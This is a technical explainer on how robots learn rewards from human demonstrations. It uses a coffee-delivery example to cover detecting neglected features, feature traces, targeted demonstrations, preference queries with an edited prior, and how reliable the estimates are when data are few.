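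These odds hold only if attention and neglect were equally likely beforehand. If the engineer initially thought neglect was a quarter as likely as attention, ten demonstrations would bring the odds to a little over 2 to 1 in favour of neglect, but after three, attention would still be more likely.

A sample variance of 2.5 favors a true variance of 4 over 1, even though it is halfway between them. The break-even point is about 1.85, because sample variances are much more spread out when the true variance is 4, which makes values well below 4 quite common.

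Here is the same calculation for all four coffee features, assuming for simplicity that they share the variances of 1 and 4:

| Feature | Sample variance | Odds of neglect, ten demonstrations | Odds of neglect, three demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup tilt | 0.8 | 1 to 34 | 1 to 2.2 |
| Height above table | 1.4 | 1 to 4.5 | 1 to 1.4 |
| Distance to laptop | 2.5 | 9 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| Distance to person | 3.6 | 369 to 1 | 3.7 to 1 |

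If all 16 subsets are equally likely at first, the subset containing the laptop and the person is the most probable with either three or ten demonstrations, but its probability is 20% with three and 71% with ten. The algorithm returns the same answer both times because it reports only the most probable subset. When there are few demonstrations, the probability for each feature is worth checking too.

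### Removing irrelevant features first

A feature that the demonstrator has no reason to care about, such as distance to an apple, will usually vary widely, so the algorithm would flag it and the robot would ask the demonstrator about it unnecessarily. Merker, Walker and Bobu therefore use the language model GPT-5.2 to remove irrelevant features before the algorithm compares variances. The model receives a description of the task and the whole feature list, and assesses one feature at a time.

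Under the prompt's strict standard, a feature counts as relevant only if a typical person would expect that ignoring it would commonly lead to a clearly undesirable outcome, and the model must reject any feature whose effect is unclear. This helps avoid pointless questions but works poorly for finding a missing feature. A demonstrator might avoid the left end of the table because it wobbles, which is a good reason but not one a typical person would expect. The filter would probably remove that feature, so the variance would never be examined.

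The researchers' test of the filter was also fairly easy. They added the distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker as features in the coffee task, and gave all four a true weight of zero. It would have been harder to decide whether the demonstrator minds noise, or cares about an old laptop that no longer works. If the demonstrator doesn't care about the laptop, the filter will still keep that feature because most people would care, and the feature's wide variation will look like neglect rather than indifference.

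In their October paper, Merker and colleagues ask the language model about each feature ten times and take the majority answer. They also use the share of votes as a measure of confidence, so a feature rejected six to four is assumed less strictly to have zero weight than one rejected unanimously. This helps with borderline cases, but not with a concern that the model consistently rates as unimportant, because the vote against it will be unanimous.

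### Attention does not always reduce variance

The worked example assumed that attention lowers the variance from 4 to 1, but the noisily rational model doesn't guarantee this. If the counts for all the possible paths were normally distributed, a higher β would shift the average count and leave the variance unchanged. The variance falls in practice because features have limits. A level cup can't get any more level, so a careful demonstrator's counts cluster near the maximum.

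Moderate attention to some features even increases the variance. Suppose nine of ten possible paths pass close to the bystander (a count of 0), one passes at a distance (a count of 1), and the paths are otherwise equally good.

| βw for distance to person | Share of distant paths | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.09 |
| 2.2 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 4.4 | 90% | 0.09 |
| 6.6 | 99% | 0.01 |

A demonstrator who makes some effort to avoid the bystander varies almost three times as much as one who ignores them completely. The simulated demonstrators don't cover this middle range because their β is either 80 or zero. This problem follows from the model, and the paper doesn't discuss it. Comparing averages as well as variances would reveal it here, since the share of distant paths rises steadily with attention.

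The high β is also a problem because real people are unlikely to be as consistent as a simulation with a β of 80. In the example with reference variances of 1 and 4, a careful person whose true variance is 2 would have an observed variance above the break-even point about half the time.

In human movement, too, people can be controlling a feature that varies widely. Rácz and Valero-Cuevas (2013), in *Spatio-temporal analysis reveals active control of both task-relevant and task-irrelevant variables*, had 12 people hold an object still with a thumb and two fingers. More than 98% of the variation in finger force was in how hard they squeezed, which doesn't move the object, and less than 2% was in imbalances that would move it. From how the forces changed over time, the researchers found that people were correcting the squeeze as well at some time scales, although this pattern of variation is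 usually taken to mean that the squeeze is uncontrolled. The study measured variation within a single grip rather than between demonstrations, so it shows only that the general rule that wide variation means neglect has exceptions.

### Features that vary together

The algorithm multiplies the probabilities of the separate variances, which is correct only if the variances are independent once we know which features the demonstrator attended to. Merker, Walker and Bobu acknowledge that features are often correlated in practice.

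The algorithm can therefore count the same evidence twice. Suppose that the bystander sits right behind the laptop, so the two distances rise and fall together, and that both have a sample variance of 2.5 in ten demonstrations. The algorithm multiplies the 9-to-1 odds for each feature and favours neglect of both over attention to both by 81 to 1. The odds should still be 9 to 1, because the second variance adds no evidence to the first.

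Correlation between features can also hide neglect of one of them. If the demonstrator attends only to the laptop, the distance to the bystander behind it will hardly vary either, and the algorithm will classify both as attended to. Simulating the references with the same seating plan helps a little. Half of the simulated demonstrators who neglect the bystander will attend to the laptop, so the reference for neglect will include some low variances. But a single chi-squared curve fits the resulting mixture of low and high variances badly. It is safer to check which features move together in the recordings and treat their results as one result.

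### Attention that comes and goes

The paper also acknowledges that its model treats attention as fixed for a whole session, although attention may change within a single delivery. This matters because the algorithm uses a feature's total over the trajectory.

Each of the simulated trajectories has 21 recorded instants. Suppose a demonstrator controls the distance to the bystander tightly for the five instants when the cup goes past, with a variance of 0.05 at each, and ignores it for the other 16, with a variance of 1 at each. If the instants vary independently, the sum of the distances has a variance of 16.25. For a demonstrator who ignored the bystander throughout, it would be 21. These two variances are hard to tell apart with ten demonstrations, even though the first demonstrator was careful whenever it mattered.

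Calculating the variance separately for each part of the task would reveal the difference. *Learning Context-Adaptive Task Constraints for Robotic Manipulation* (2020) does this for a robot that rotates an object with two arms. The demonstrations started from different poses and ended in the same one, so the variance of each hand's position started large and shrank, and the method gave those positions more importance as the task went on. The position of one hand relative to the other varied little throughout, so it was important from the start. An engineer who splits the coffee task this way needs new references for each part, and making more comparisons increases the chance that one of them will be misleading.

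### The number of subsets

Each additional feature doubles the number of subsets, from 16 with four features to 256 with eight and about a million with 20. Merker, Walker and Bobu cite this growth as a second reason to filter the list.

Some of these comparisons can be avoided. Because the probabilities multiply, the best subset contains every feature that is more likely than not to be neglected, provided that the prior also treats the features independently. In the table of coffee features, this method selects the laptop and the person after four comparisons instead of 16, and with twenty features it would need 20. Arora and colleagues used a similar shortcut for the 64 possible patterns of attention to their six job attributes, which let them estimate six extra numbers instead of 63. They describe the independence assumption as a drawback, and it would be one here too if, for example, people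 who forget the bystander also tend to forget the laptop.

The references don't need to cover every subset of features either. With 20 features, an engineer could simulate attention to a few hundred randomly chosen subsets and still have plenty of examples of each feature being attended to and neglected.

### People who vary a feature on purpose

Suppose a demonstrator keeps well away from the laptop when the cup is full, with a count of 5, and doesn't bother when it is empty, with a count of 1. Five deliveries of each kind give a sample variance of 4.44. The formula then gives odds of about 6,400 to 1 in favor of neglect, even though the demonstrator controlled the distance perfectly. Sorting the demonstrations by how full the cup was would give a variance of zero in each group.

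Good teachers may do something similar, deliberately showing a robot several acceptable distances. This problem follows from the algorithm, and the researchers don't list it as a limitation. They describe an inattentive demonstrator as one who didn't think to vary a feature informatively, which suggests that an attentive one might vary it more.

Different people can also attend to the same feature differently. In the paper's user study, asking participants to focus on distance to the human raised the standard deviation of their average distances from 0.022 to 0.099, apparently because some demonstrated a safe working distance and others stayed as far away as they could. Pooling demonstrations from several people could therefore make a feature look neglected even though everyone was thinking about it.

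### Features that the room holds constant

The opposite error is probably the most dangerous for the coffee task. If the bystander sits at the far end of the room all afternoon, the distance to them barely changes, whether or not the demonstrator is attending to them. With a sample variance of zero, the formula gives odds of 512 to 1 that the demonstrator was attending to the bystander. The robot would then rely on a weight even though the demonstrations contain almost no information about it.

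Merker, Walker and Bobu name constant features as one cause of underspecification. But their algorithm uses high variance to detect underspecified features, so it will tend to classify a constant feature as well taught. If someone repeats a single delivery ten times, every feature can appear well taught, because the deliveries vary less than the references, in which simulated demonstrators carry the cup between many starting points and goals.

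The engineer can fix this by simulating both references in the actual room with the actual deliveries. Suppose that, in this room, a demonstrator who ignored the bystander would produce a variance of only 1.2, compared with 1 for an attentive one. A sample variance of zero then favours attention by only 2.3 to 1. If the two references are nearly identical, the engineer cannot tell from the demonstrations whether the person was attending to the feature, and should treat it as untested. *K-VIL* (2022), a system that learns geometric constraints from demonstrations, also depends on variation in the positions and shapes of objects to extract the right constraints. Moving the bystander between deliveries is an easy way to add variation.

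### Untested on human demonstrations

It is hard to say how often these problems would arise with real people. The paper's simulated tests favour the method because their demonstrators, like those behind its references, strongly optimise some features and ignore others. In its user study, the researchers told the robot which feature was underspecified instead of running the detector on participants' demonstrations. The later study by Merker and colleagues did the same.

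Even in the later paper's simulations, the detector sometimes flagged a feature that the demonstrator had attended to. The robot then threw away a useful weight and chose worse trajectories until answers to new questions provided a replacement.

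## Asking the person for data that settle the question

If a demonstrator passes the bystander at distances ranging from 10 to 80 cm, more deliveries of the same kind won't show whether they forgot about the bystander or don't mind how close they pass. The engineer has to ask for a different kind of data, and the best request depends on what is unknown. Sometimes nobody has written code that computes the missing feature. In other cases the code exists, but the engineer is unsure of the feature's weight or whether the demonstrator cares about the feature at all.

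### Teaching a feature without doing the task

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021), the robot asks for *feature traces* when none of its features can explain a person's push, which shows up as a low β. To give a trace, the person moves the arm from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, without having to assign numerical values. For closeness to the laptop, they start with the cup over the keyboard and move it away until they are comfortable with the distance.

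A neural network φ learns the feature from the order of the states. As with calibrated features, the method assumes that a person ranks state s above state s′ on this feature with probability

P(s ≻ s′) = exp(φ(s)) / [exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))].

Training minimises

L = −Σ log P(s ≻ s′) − ½ Σ [log P(s ≻ s′) + log P(s′ ≻ s)].

The first sum runs over every pair of states on the same trace, where s is the earlier state. If the network gives 0.9 to the earlier state and 0.2 to the later one, the pair adds 0.40 to the loss. If it wrongly swaps those values, the pair adds 1.10.

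Ordering alone would let the network give 0.9 to the start of one trace and 0.3 to the start of another, even though both start over the keyboard. The second sum prevents this. It runs over pairs of starting states and pairs of final states, and it is smallest when both states in a pair have the same value. (For features where a trace can't run all the way from strong to weak, the person can rate its two ends from 0 to 10.)

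A few traces produce a lot of training data this way. Ten 31-state traces give 4,650 ordered pairs but only 90 pairs that should be equal, so Bobu's team copied each of those 90 pairs five times and multiplied its loss by ten.

Traces teach the robot what the feature is, but not how much it counts. The robot adds the new feature with a weight of zero. It then goes back to the push it couldn't explain, updates that weight as it would after any correction, and plans a new path.

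#### Results with an expert and with novices

Someone who knew the method taught six features to a real seven-jointed arm. Bobu's team compared each learned feature with the true one at 10,000 arm positions, many of them far from any trace. In their longer 2022 paper, they report that height above the table and distance to the laptop needed only four traces. A feature that penalised passing over two objects, and to a lesser extent between them, needed many more, and the network still did not learn its finer structure.

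They then removed one feature at a time from the robot's list and compared traces with deep IRL, which learned a reward from the raw state and the remaining features. The missing feature was distance to the laptop, height above the table, or a personal-space feature that kept the arm farther away in front of a person than at their side. Each method used up to ten traces or ten demonstrations, and the demonstrations contained more recorded states. The reward learned with traces was closer to the true one at every amount of data and improved steadily with more traces. The deep IRL reward did not improve steadily with more demonstrations and depended heavily on which demonstrations it was learned from.

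Some of this success came from choosing the network's inputs well. The recording held 27 numbers for positions and nine for the gripper's orientation, and the network often learned accidental correlations when it received all 36. For the main results, the network therefore received only positions or only orientations. An automatic rule for choosing between them was right about 85% of the time, but asking the person whether the feature concerns position or orientation would be simpler.

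In the user study, 12 people gave ten traces for each of three features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. The features learned from these traces were much closer in quality to an expert's than to an untrained network's. When combined with an expert's corrections, these features also gave better rewards than deep IRL trained on an expert's demonstrations with the real arm.

That result held when one feature was missing. When Bobu and colleagues built the whole reward from features taught by these novices, it had no reliable advantage over deep IRL. The comparison put the method at a disadvantage because the novices taught with a mouse, which several complained about. Still, errors in several features can add up, so it makes sense to use traces for the one missing feature and keep the hand-written code for the rest.

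All 12 participants had a technical background, and the experimenters told them which feature to teach. The study therefore doesn't show whether someone who has just pushed the arm away from a bystander could work out that they should teach "closeness to the person". Bobu and colleagues also expect trouble with abstract features such as comfort, and with hard limits that a gradual movement doesn't express.

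The robot can also learn a stand-in for the intended feature from the traces. If every trace starts over the laptop and moves to the right, the cup's left-to-right position explains the ordering as well as distance to the laptop does. If the bystander sits behind the laptop, distance to the bystander may explain it equally well. In the robot experiments, the expert moved away from the laptop in several directions and at several heights. When the feature had to work with the laptop in a new place, the expert taught it with the laptop in different places.

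### Demonstrations aimed at a named feature

When the feature already has a formula, teaching it again wastes the person's time. *Robots That Know What to Ask* instead uses the variance across demonstrations to identify features the person may have neglected, and has the robot ask for a few more demonstrations that focus on them. In the user study, an experimenter read out the robot's request, which began "I am uncertain how to handle", named the feature, and asked the person to show how best to move to the edge of the table while focusing on it.

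The old and new demonstrations now reflect different patterns of attention, so the method gives each set its own list of rationality coefficients and finds the weights w that maximise

Σ log P(τ | w, β_initial) + Σ log P(τ | w, β_targeted).

The first sum runs over the initial demonstrations and the second over the targeted ones. The neglected features have a low coefficient in β_initial and a high one in β_targeted, and the reverse is true of the other features. Both sums use the same weights because the person's preferences haven't changed.

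The earlier example of the two coffee paths shows why the separate lists matter. The wide path is 1.0 farther from the person and 0.5 closer to the laptop. With true weights of 0.6 for the person and 0.4 for the laptop, and a β of 5 for each feature they attend to, a demonstrator who forgets the person takes the wide path 27% of the time. After the request, they think only about the person, so the log odds of the wide path are 5 × 0.6 × 1.0 = 3 and they take it 95% of the time.

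With ten initial deliveries and five targeted ones, they take the wide path on about half of the 15 trips. A learner that pools all the trips under one β infers log odds of about zero, which would mean the person matters half as much as the laptop. A learner that keeps the initial and targeted trips in separate lists gets both weights right. The initial trips give −2.5w_L = −1, so the laptop weight w_L is 0.4, and the targeted trips give 5w_P = 3, so the person weight w_P is 0.6.

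These estimates are correct only because the demonstrator behaved exactly as the model assumes. If the demonstrator had also paid attention to the laptop during the targeted trips, they would have taken the wide path 88% of the time, and this extra care would have lowered the inferred person weight to 0.4, the same as the laptop's.

#### Simulated demonstrators

In the simulations, a demonstrator gave ten initial demonstrations while ignoring one or two of the four coffee features, then gave up to five targeted demonstrations. The researchers scored a learned reward by averaging the true reward of the 20 test trajectories it ranked highest, as a fraction of the range between the best and worst test trajectories.

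Asking about the features the detector picked out worked better than asking about random ones, whichever single feature the demonstrator had ignored. It also helped when the demonstrator had ignored two features, but how much depended on the pair. Height above the table was a partial exception, because demonstrators who attended to the other three features kept the cup low anyway. Ignoring a feature doesn't always produce bad behaviour, so an engineer with little of the demonstrator's time could check how much a feature affects the planned path before asking about it.

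In the tests that included irrelevant objects such as the apple, the researchers assumed that a person asked to focus only on irrelevant features would repeat their original behaviour. Real people might instead steer round the apple to oblige the robot, and the learner would then infer that they prefer to avoid it.

#### What the user study measured

Twelve people guided a real robot arm carrying a mug, with distance to the person as the neglected feature in one task and distance to the laptop in the other. Each participant gave three demonstrations per task under three conditions. The robot asked for demonstrations without guidance, or first showed the path it rated best, or named the feature it was uncertain about. The researchers added each person's demonstrations to a fixed earlier set, refitted the reward and measured the change in its score.

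| Request | Change in normalised reward |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| Robot shows its current path | −0.016 |
| Robot names the feature | +0.021 |

Naming the feature was significantly better than either alternative, although 0.021 is only about 2% of the range between the worst and best trajectories. However, only the naming condition used separate lists of coefficients. When the researchers gave all its demonstrations equal weight, the change was −0.017, nearly the same as with no guidance. When they used separate lists in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly (p ≥ 0.183).

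Much of the gain therefore came from knowing what people had attended to, rather than from better demonstrations. The message is still useful. Without it, a robot has no good reason to assume that somebody was thinking about the bystander, and participants who watched the robot's path often misidentified the feature it had wrong. But an engineer who sends the message and then pools all the data may gain nothing, so each demonstration should be saved with the instruction that came before it.

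People followed the robot's message. When it mentioned the person, the average distance to the person barely changed, but distance to the laptop varied more than three times as much between participants as it did without guidance. Participants had become less careful about features the robot didn't mention. They also disagreed about how much distance the message required, so the paper suggests showing a picture of the intended behaviour as well as naming the feature. Asking "how close is too close?" might also help.

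Naming the feature didn't make the work noticeably easier. Workload ratings and the time per demonstration were similar in all three conditions. Five people preferred having the feature named, five preferred seeing the robot's path, and two preferred no guidance. One person who preferred the path found it easier to make a small change to an existing movement than to invent a new one.

### Preference questions with an edited prior

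A second attempt at guiding the arm may fail for the same reason as the first. Merker and colleagues therefore have the robot show two trajectories on a screen and ask which one the person prefers. Neither trajectory has to run on the real arm, so the robot can safely ask about a path that passes very close to the bystander.

The usual approach starts from the probabilities that the demonstrations gave to each set of weights, then asks the questions expected to reduce the uncertainty most. But if the demonstrator neglected the bystander, those probabilities may be confidently wrong. Merker and colleagues correct them before asking anything. They summarise the probabilities as a Gaussian, with a mean and a precision for the weights (precision is one divided by the variance, so a high value means a confident estimate). Then they edit it according to how well the demonstrations taught each feature:

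- For well-taught features, they keep the mean and the precision, including any correlations among those features.
- For neglected features, they set both to zero, which makes every value equally likely before the first question.
- For irrelevant features, they set the mean to zero and the precision to cτ. Here c is the share of a language model's votes that called the feature irrelevant, and τ is the median precision of the well-taught features.

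They also remove any correlation between the three groups, and limit the whole list of weights to a length of at most 1.

Here is an invented example, in which the well-taught features all have a standard deviation of 0.10 and nine of ten votes call the apple irrelevant:

| Feature | Weight after the demonstrations | Weight after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to laptop (well taught) | 0.40 ± 0.10 | 0.40 ± 0.10 |
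| Distance to person (neglected) | −0.05 ± 0.10 | Any value within the length limit |
| Distance to apple (irrelevant) | 0.20 ± 0.20 | 0 ± 0.11 |

Suppose the true weight for the person is 0.6. Under the unedited Gaussian, 0.6 is 6.5 standard deviations from the mean of −0.05, so it starts out about 1.5 billion times less likely than −0.05. The robot shows the person two paths that differ only by 1.0 in distance to the person, with β = 5. With a weight of 0.6, the person would pick the more distant path 95% of the time, compared with 44% for a weight of −0.05. Each time the person picks the more distant path, the odds in favour of 0.6 grow by a factor of about 2.2, so the person would have to pick it about 27 times in a row to make the two weights equally likely. After the edit, picking it once is enough to make 0.6 more likely than −0.05.

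#### How the robot picks its questions

The robot chooses the pair of trajectories whose comparison is expected to give the most information about the weights. Suppose the laptop weight is known and the person weight is equally likely to be 0.6 or −0.6. If two paths differ only in distance to the laptop, the answer gives no information about the person weight. If they differ by 1.0 in distance to the person, the more distant path has a 95% chance of being chosen under one weight and a 5% chance under the other, so the answer gives about 0.73 bits. An ordinary rule for choosing questions therefore concentrates on the neglected feature, provided the prior is uncertain about that feature's weight.

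Merker and colleagues tested the method on the coffee task and on one where an arm carries a pointed utensil past a stove and a person. Simulated demonstrators neglected one or two features, which gave 20 cases. On average across these cases, the edited prior beat the standard method by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove task, when the demonstrator had neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

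The gain came from the edits, since without them the Gaussian summary did worse than the standard method. Correcting only the irrelevant features helped less than the full edit, so much of the benefit came from discarding what the demonstrations seemed to show about the neglected features.

They also tested the learned rewards on a real arm that carried a knife and had to avoid a stove and a cat. When the demonstrations had neglected the cat, the knife passed substantially closer to it after ten standard questions than after ten questions with the edited prior. When the demonstrations had neglected where the knife pointed, all the methods did about equally well, because the knife's direction varied so much across the available trajectories that even random questions revealed the preference.

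#### Twelve people answering questions

In the user study, 12 people each answered ten questions per task, with and without the edited prior, and with and without a message naming the neglected feature. Both the prior and the message significantly improved the learned reward. Each alone helped about equally, and together they helped more than their separate effects would suggest.

In the study, the robot had the true division of features into well-taught, neglected and irrelevant, and the initial demonstrations came from a simulation. The study shows that people can answer the questions usefully when the diagnosis is right, but it doesn't test what happens when the detector is wrong. The detector might label the laptop feature as neglected and delete a careful person's weight on it, or treat the bystander feature as well taught because the bystander never moved. In the second case, the robot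 is wrongly confident and has little reason to ask.

The message made the questions easier to answer and lowered the workload rating from about 25 to about 17 out of 100. Merker and colleagues compared these ratings with ratings from people who had guided the real arm after hearing a named feature. Physical demand was 3.8 for questions and 31.7 for demonstrations. Overall workload was 17.4 for questions and 24.2 for demonstrations, but the difference wasn't significant and nearly disappeared when physical demand was excluded. Answering questions saves people from pushing a heavy arm, but there is little evidence that it takes less thought.

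#### When focused answers start to hurt

If people consider only the bystander, their answers contain no information about how to balance the bystander against the laptop. In simulations with one neglected feature, the learned reward improved quickly with focused answers, peaked after a few questions and then got worse.

The length limit explains the decline. Suppose the true weights are 0.6 for the person and 0.8 for the laptop, and the demonstrations taught the laptop weight correctly. Consistent answers about the person push the person weight up from zero. If it reaches 0.8, the laptop weight can be at most 0.6, because the squares of the weights can't add up to more than 1. The robot then gives more weight to the person than to the laptop. Answers that ignore the laptop can't correct this, but a question that trades one distance against the other could, if the person answering considered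 both.

Yet the message helped the human participants after ten questions, also with a single neglected feature, possibly because the simulated people already weighed every feature correctly without the message, so it could only take information away. Real people comparing two moving arms may overlook the bystander unless somebody mentions them. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another preferred to balance all the features.

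Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot becomes more certain, but they haven't tested when to do so. A reasonable plan would be to include a message naming the bystander with the first few questions, then drop the message and show pairs in which keeping a safer distance from the bystander means doing worse on something else.

### Asking whether the feature matters

The robot doesn't directly ask the person whether a feature matters in any of these requests. *Robots That Know What to Ask* proposes, as future work, that the robot name the features it is uncertain about and ask whether they matter before it collects any demonstrations.

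Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, call this a feature query. They distinguish it from a label query, where the robot performs the task and asks whether it did so correctly, and a demonstration query, where it sets up a situation and asks for a demonstration. To see which kinds of query people ask when learning a task, they showed 12 participants two videos of each of four tasks, such as stacking coloured circles in a certain pattern, and let them ask any questions they liked before trying it. Participants asked about 41 questions each, of which 82% were feature queries, 14% label queries and 4% demonstration queries.

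The feature queries took four forms, shown here with invented versions for the coffee task:

| Form | Share | Coffee example |
|---|---|---|
| Does the feature matter? | 28% | Does it matter how close the cup gets to the person? |
| Must it have this value? | 35% | Does the cup have to stay 50 cm away? |
| May it have this value? | 27% | Can the cup pass within 20 cm? |
| What values may it have? | 10% | How close can the cup come? |

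The questions about values are useful after a "yes" because they can reveal that 30 cm is fine and that extra distance adds no benefit. A single linear weight can't represent such a threshold, and participants given only the feature's name had disagreed about this.

People also interacted with the scene in about 62% of their questions. One participant asked whether they could lower a block without tilting it, and held the block that way to show what they meant. A robot could hold the cup 20 cm from an empty chair and ask whether that is too close, so the person wouldn't have to judge a distance in centimetres.

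In a second experiment, people taught skills to a humanoid robot that asked all three types of question. They found label queries the easiest to answer, but according to Georgia Tech, where both researchers worked, 72% thought feature queries were the smartest. How smart a question seems has some practical importance, because Cakmak and Thomaz had found in earlier work that teachers sometimes ignore questions they consider bad.

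#### What a yes is worth

A feature query can help the robot tell someone who forgot the bystander from someone who doesn't care. Suppose the two explanations are equally likely, people who care say "yes, it matters" 95% of the time, and people who don't care say so 30% of the time because it seems the responsible answer. A "yes" then raises the probability that the person cares to 76%, while a "no" lowers it to about 7%. The "no" is stronger evidence, so the robot should still check a "yes" by seeing whether the person will give up anything for the bystander.

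A person's answer about a specific feature doesn't give its weight, and it covers only features somebody thought to ask about. An open question such as "what else matters?" avoids the second limit in principle, but in the pilot study by Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, nobody did better than chance at identifying the relevant properties unaided. Asking both kinds of question takes almost no effort.

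#### Adding reasons to a comparison

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) combines feature queries with preference questions. The person says which of two options they prefer, both overall and on each feature separately, and describes in words what mattered. In the coffee task, the answers about each feature would show directly whether someone wants more or less distance from the laptop.

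The method uses the features a description leaves out to generate extra comparisons. If someone prefers one path "because it stays away from the person", the method treats the unmentioned features as irrelevant to that choice. It swaps their values between the two paths and records the same preference. If the description mentions one of six features, there are 31 ways to swap some or all of the other five, so one answer yields up to 31 extra comparisons. A description that mentions three features yields up to seven, and one that mentions all six yields none.

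A demonstrator's silence about a feature can be misleading, however. Suppose path A is 0.3 farther from the person than path B and 0.4 farther from the laptop, and both weights are 0.6. The demonstrator prefers A by 0.42 and mentions only the person, having no reason to mention the laptop because A is better in both respects. If the two paths' laptop distances are then swapped, A is worse by 0.06, but the method still records it as the better path. Instructions cause the same problem in Masked IRL, and the remedy is similar. The engineer can treat an unmentioned feature as irrelevant only if the demonstrator, when asked, says it is.

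Peng and colleagues tested the method on a task of choosing mushrooms described by six features, such as colour and smell. With simulated answers, it needed fewer comparisons to learn an accurate reward than ordinary preference questions did, and its advantage was greatest when only one feature mattered. It also did better on a flight-booking task, where a language model extracted the relevant features from descriptions that real people had written.

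They then recruited 36 people, 12 for each kind of question, and asked each for 30 answers. People asked about every feature took significantly longer than those who made plain comparisons, and found it harder to describe their preferences. Those who also wrote descriptions didn't take significantly longer than the plain comparison group or report significantly more difficulty or frustration. This is odd, because they answered the same feature questions and wrote descriptions as well. With 12 people in each group, the difference may reflect who happened to be in each one.

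The participants also received a written reward function and learned to calculate each mushroom's score from it, so they could look up which features mattered. A person teaching a robot in their kitchen has no such list and may not realize they have been avoiding the bystander's elbow until someone asks.

### Choosing what to ask for

For the coffee task, it takes the least effort to ask first whether distance to the bystander matters and roughly how close is too close. If it matters and the robot can compute the distance, preference questions can then set the weight. Targeted demonstrations are more useful when the person can show a good path unlike any of the robot's available trajectories. If no existing feature captures what the person means, they should give traces before doing any of this. Traces only work if the robot's input includes the relevant positions, so if the equipment can't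 detect the bystander, someone has to add a sensor first.

| Request | When to use it | What it settles | Cost to the person | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature traces | The person knows what is missing, but no formula for it exists | How strongly each state expresses the feature; a correction or demonstration must still set its weight | About 4 traces for a simple feature and 10 or more for a complex one, with physical effort on a real arm | Traces in one direction teach a stand-in; abstract features are hard to show |
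| Demonstrations aimed at a named feature | The feature has a formula, and the person can show good behaviour | The direction and rough size of the weight, if the learner knows what the person attended to | A few more demonstrations, with high physical demand | Pooling them with the old data cancels the benefit; people interpret the feature's name differently |
| Preference questions with an edited prior | The diagnosis is trustworthy, and the robot can show varied paths | The weight, and trade-offs if the person considers every feature | About 5 to 10 questions, with little physical effort | A wrong diagnosis deletes good information; focusing on one feature for too long distorts the balance |
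| Asking whether a feature matters | The feature has a name, and the person may have neglected it or not care about it | Relevance, and acceptable values if the robot asks about them | Seconds for one feature, but tiring for a long list | People say yes out of caution, or don't know; the answer gives no weight |

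## How conclusions hold up when demonstrations are few or noisy

An engineer will get only a little more data from the person, perhaps five more deliveries or answers to ten preference questions. Weights inferred from so little data contain sampling error, so a different set of deliveries by the same person would give somewhat different weights. This error shrinks as data accumulate. The learner may also be misspecified, meaning that its model of how the person's behaviour depends on their reward is wrong. More data don't correct this problem, and they make the wrong weights look more precise.

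### How many demonstrations it takes to match an expert

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, that a policy matching the expert's feature counts earns almost the expert's reward, requires knowing those counts. A learner has only the average over m demonstrations, so Abbeel and Ng also worked out how large m should be. With k features between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ, the loss stays below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

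m ≥ [2k / (ε(1 − γ))²] × ln(2k/δ).

No count can exceed 1/(1 − γ), so Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded quantities is likely to stray from its true value, gives each feature at most a 2 exp(−2m(1 − γ)²t²) chance of an error above t. Set t = ε/(2√k). If none of the k errors exceeds t, their combined length is at most ε/2, which leaves the other ε/2 for the learner's failure to match the estimated counts. Adding up the k chances and requiring the total to be at most δ gives the formula.

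For the coffee task, k is 4, and γ = 0.8 gives a maximum count of 5, the same as five undiscounted instants. If ε is 0.4, the difference in reward between the wide and direct paths, and δ is 0.05, then m must be at least 1,250 × ln 160, or about 6,300 demonstrations. Doubling the features to eight raises the requirement to about 14,400. With four features and ten demonstrations, the formula guarantees only that the loss is below about 10.1, which is uninformative because two lists of four counts between 0 and 5 can't differ by more than 10.

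The bound allows for counts that swing between their extremes, but real counts usually vary much less. If each count has a standard deviation of 0.5, the vector of errors in the four averages typically has a length of about 0.3 after ten demonstrations. A learner that matches those averages exactly would typically lose at most about 0.3. So ten demonstrations can be enough to imitate a person on the same task.

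The average feature counts may still constrain the weights only loosely. In the earlier example, the demonstrator took the wide path on nine trips out of ten, which gave an average person count of 3.9 and log odds of 2.2. One fewer wide trip would lower the count by only 0.1, but the log odds would fall to 1.4. If all ten trips had taken the wide path, no finite weights would fit.

Boularias and Chaib-draa (2010) found that learned policies are highly sensitive to errors in the feature counts when the demonstrations cover a small part of a large state space. They fill in the unseen part by assuming that the expert is nearly optimal and that the dynamics are known. This method produced good policies from few demonstrations in grid worlds and car racing. But assuming near-optimality is awkward when looking for a missing feature, because such a feature would make the expert's behaviour less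 optimal for the listed features.

### Error bars for the two rooms

In the two-room example, the demonstrator took the route farther from the person 88% of the time in both rooms, which gave weights of 1 for the person and 0 for the laptop. If an engineer estimates a frequency p from n choices, the resulting log odds have a variance of about

1 / [n p(1 − p)].

For ten choices, that is 1/(10 × 0.105), or 0.95. Write L₁ and L₂ for the log odds in the two rooms. Solving the two equations for the weights gives

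w_P = (L₁ + L₂)/4 and w_L = (L₁ − L₂)/4.

The choices in the two rooms are independent, so their variances add, and dividing by 4 divides the variance by 16. Each weight therefore has a variance of (0.95 + 0.95)/16 = 0.12 and a standard error of about 0.345. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way:

| Choices in each room | Person weight | Laptop weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 ± 0.7 | 0 ± 0.7 |
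| 100 | 1 ± 0.2 | 0 ± 0.2 |
| 460 | 1 ± 0.1 | 0 ± 0.1 |

Ten choices per room are enough to suggest that the person matters, but not to rule out that the laptop matters too. Someone with a laptop weight of 0.5, half their weight for the person, would take the route farther from the person 73% of the time in the second room. There is about a 20% chance that they would take that route on at least nine of ten trips.

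The normal approximation behind these intervals is rough at ten demonstrations, since the demonstrator takes the less favoured route only 1.2 times per room on average. In any one room, 28% of samples don't include that route at all, so the estimated log odds are infinite and the formula can't be used. This happens in at least one of the two rooms 48% of the time.

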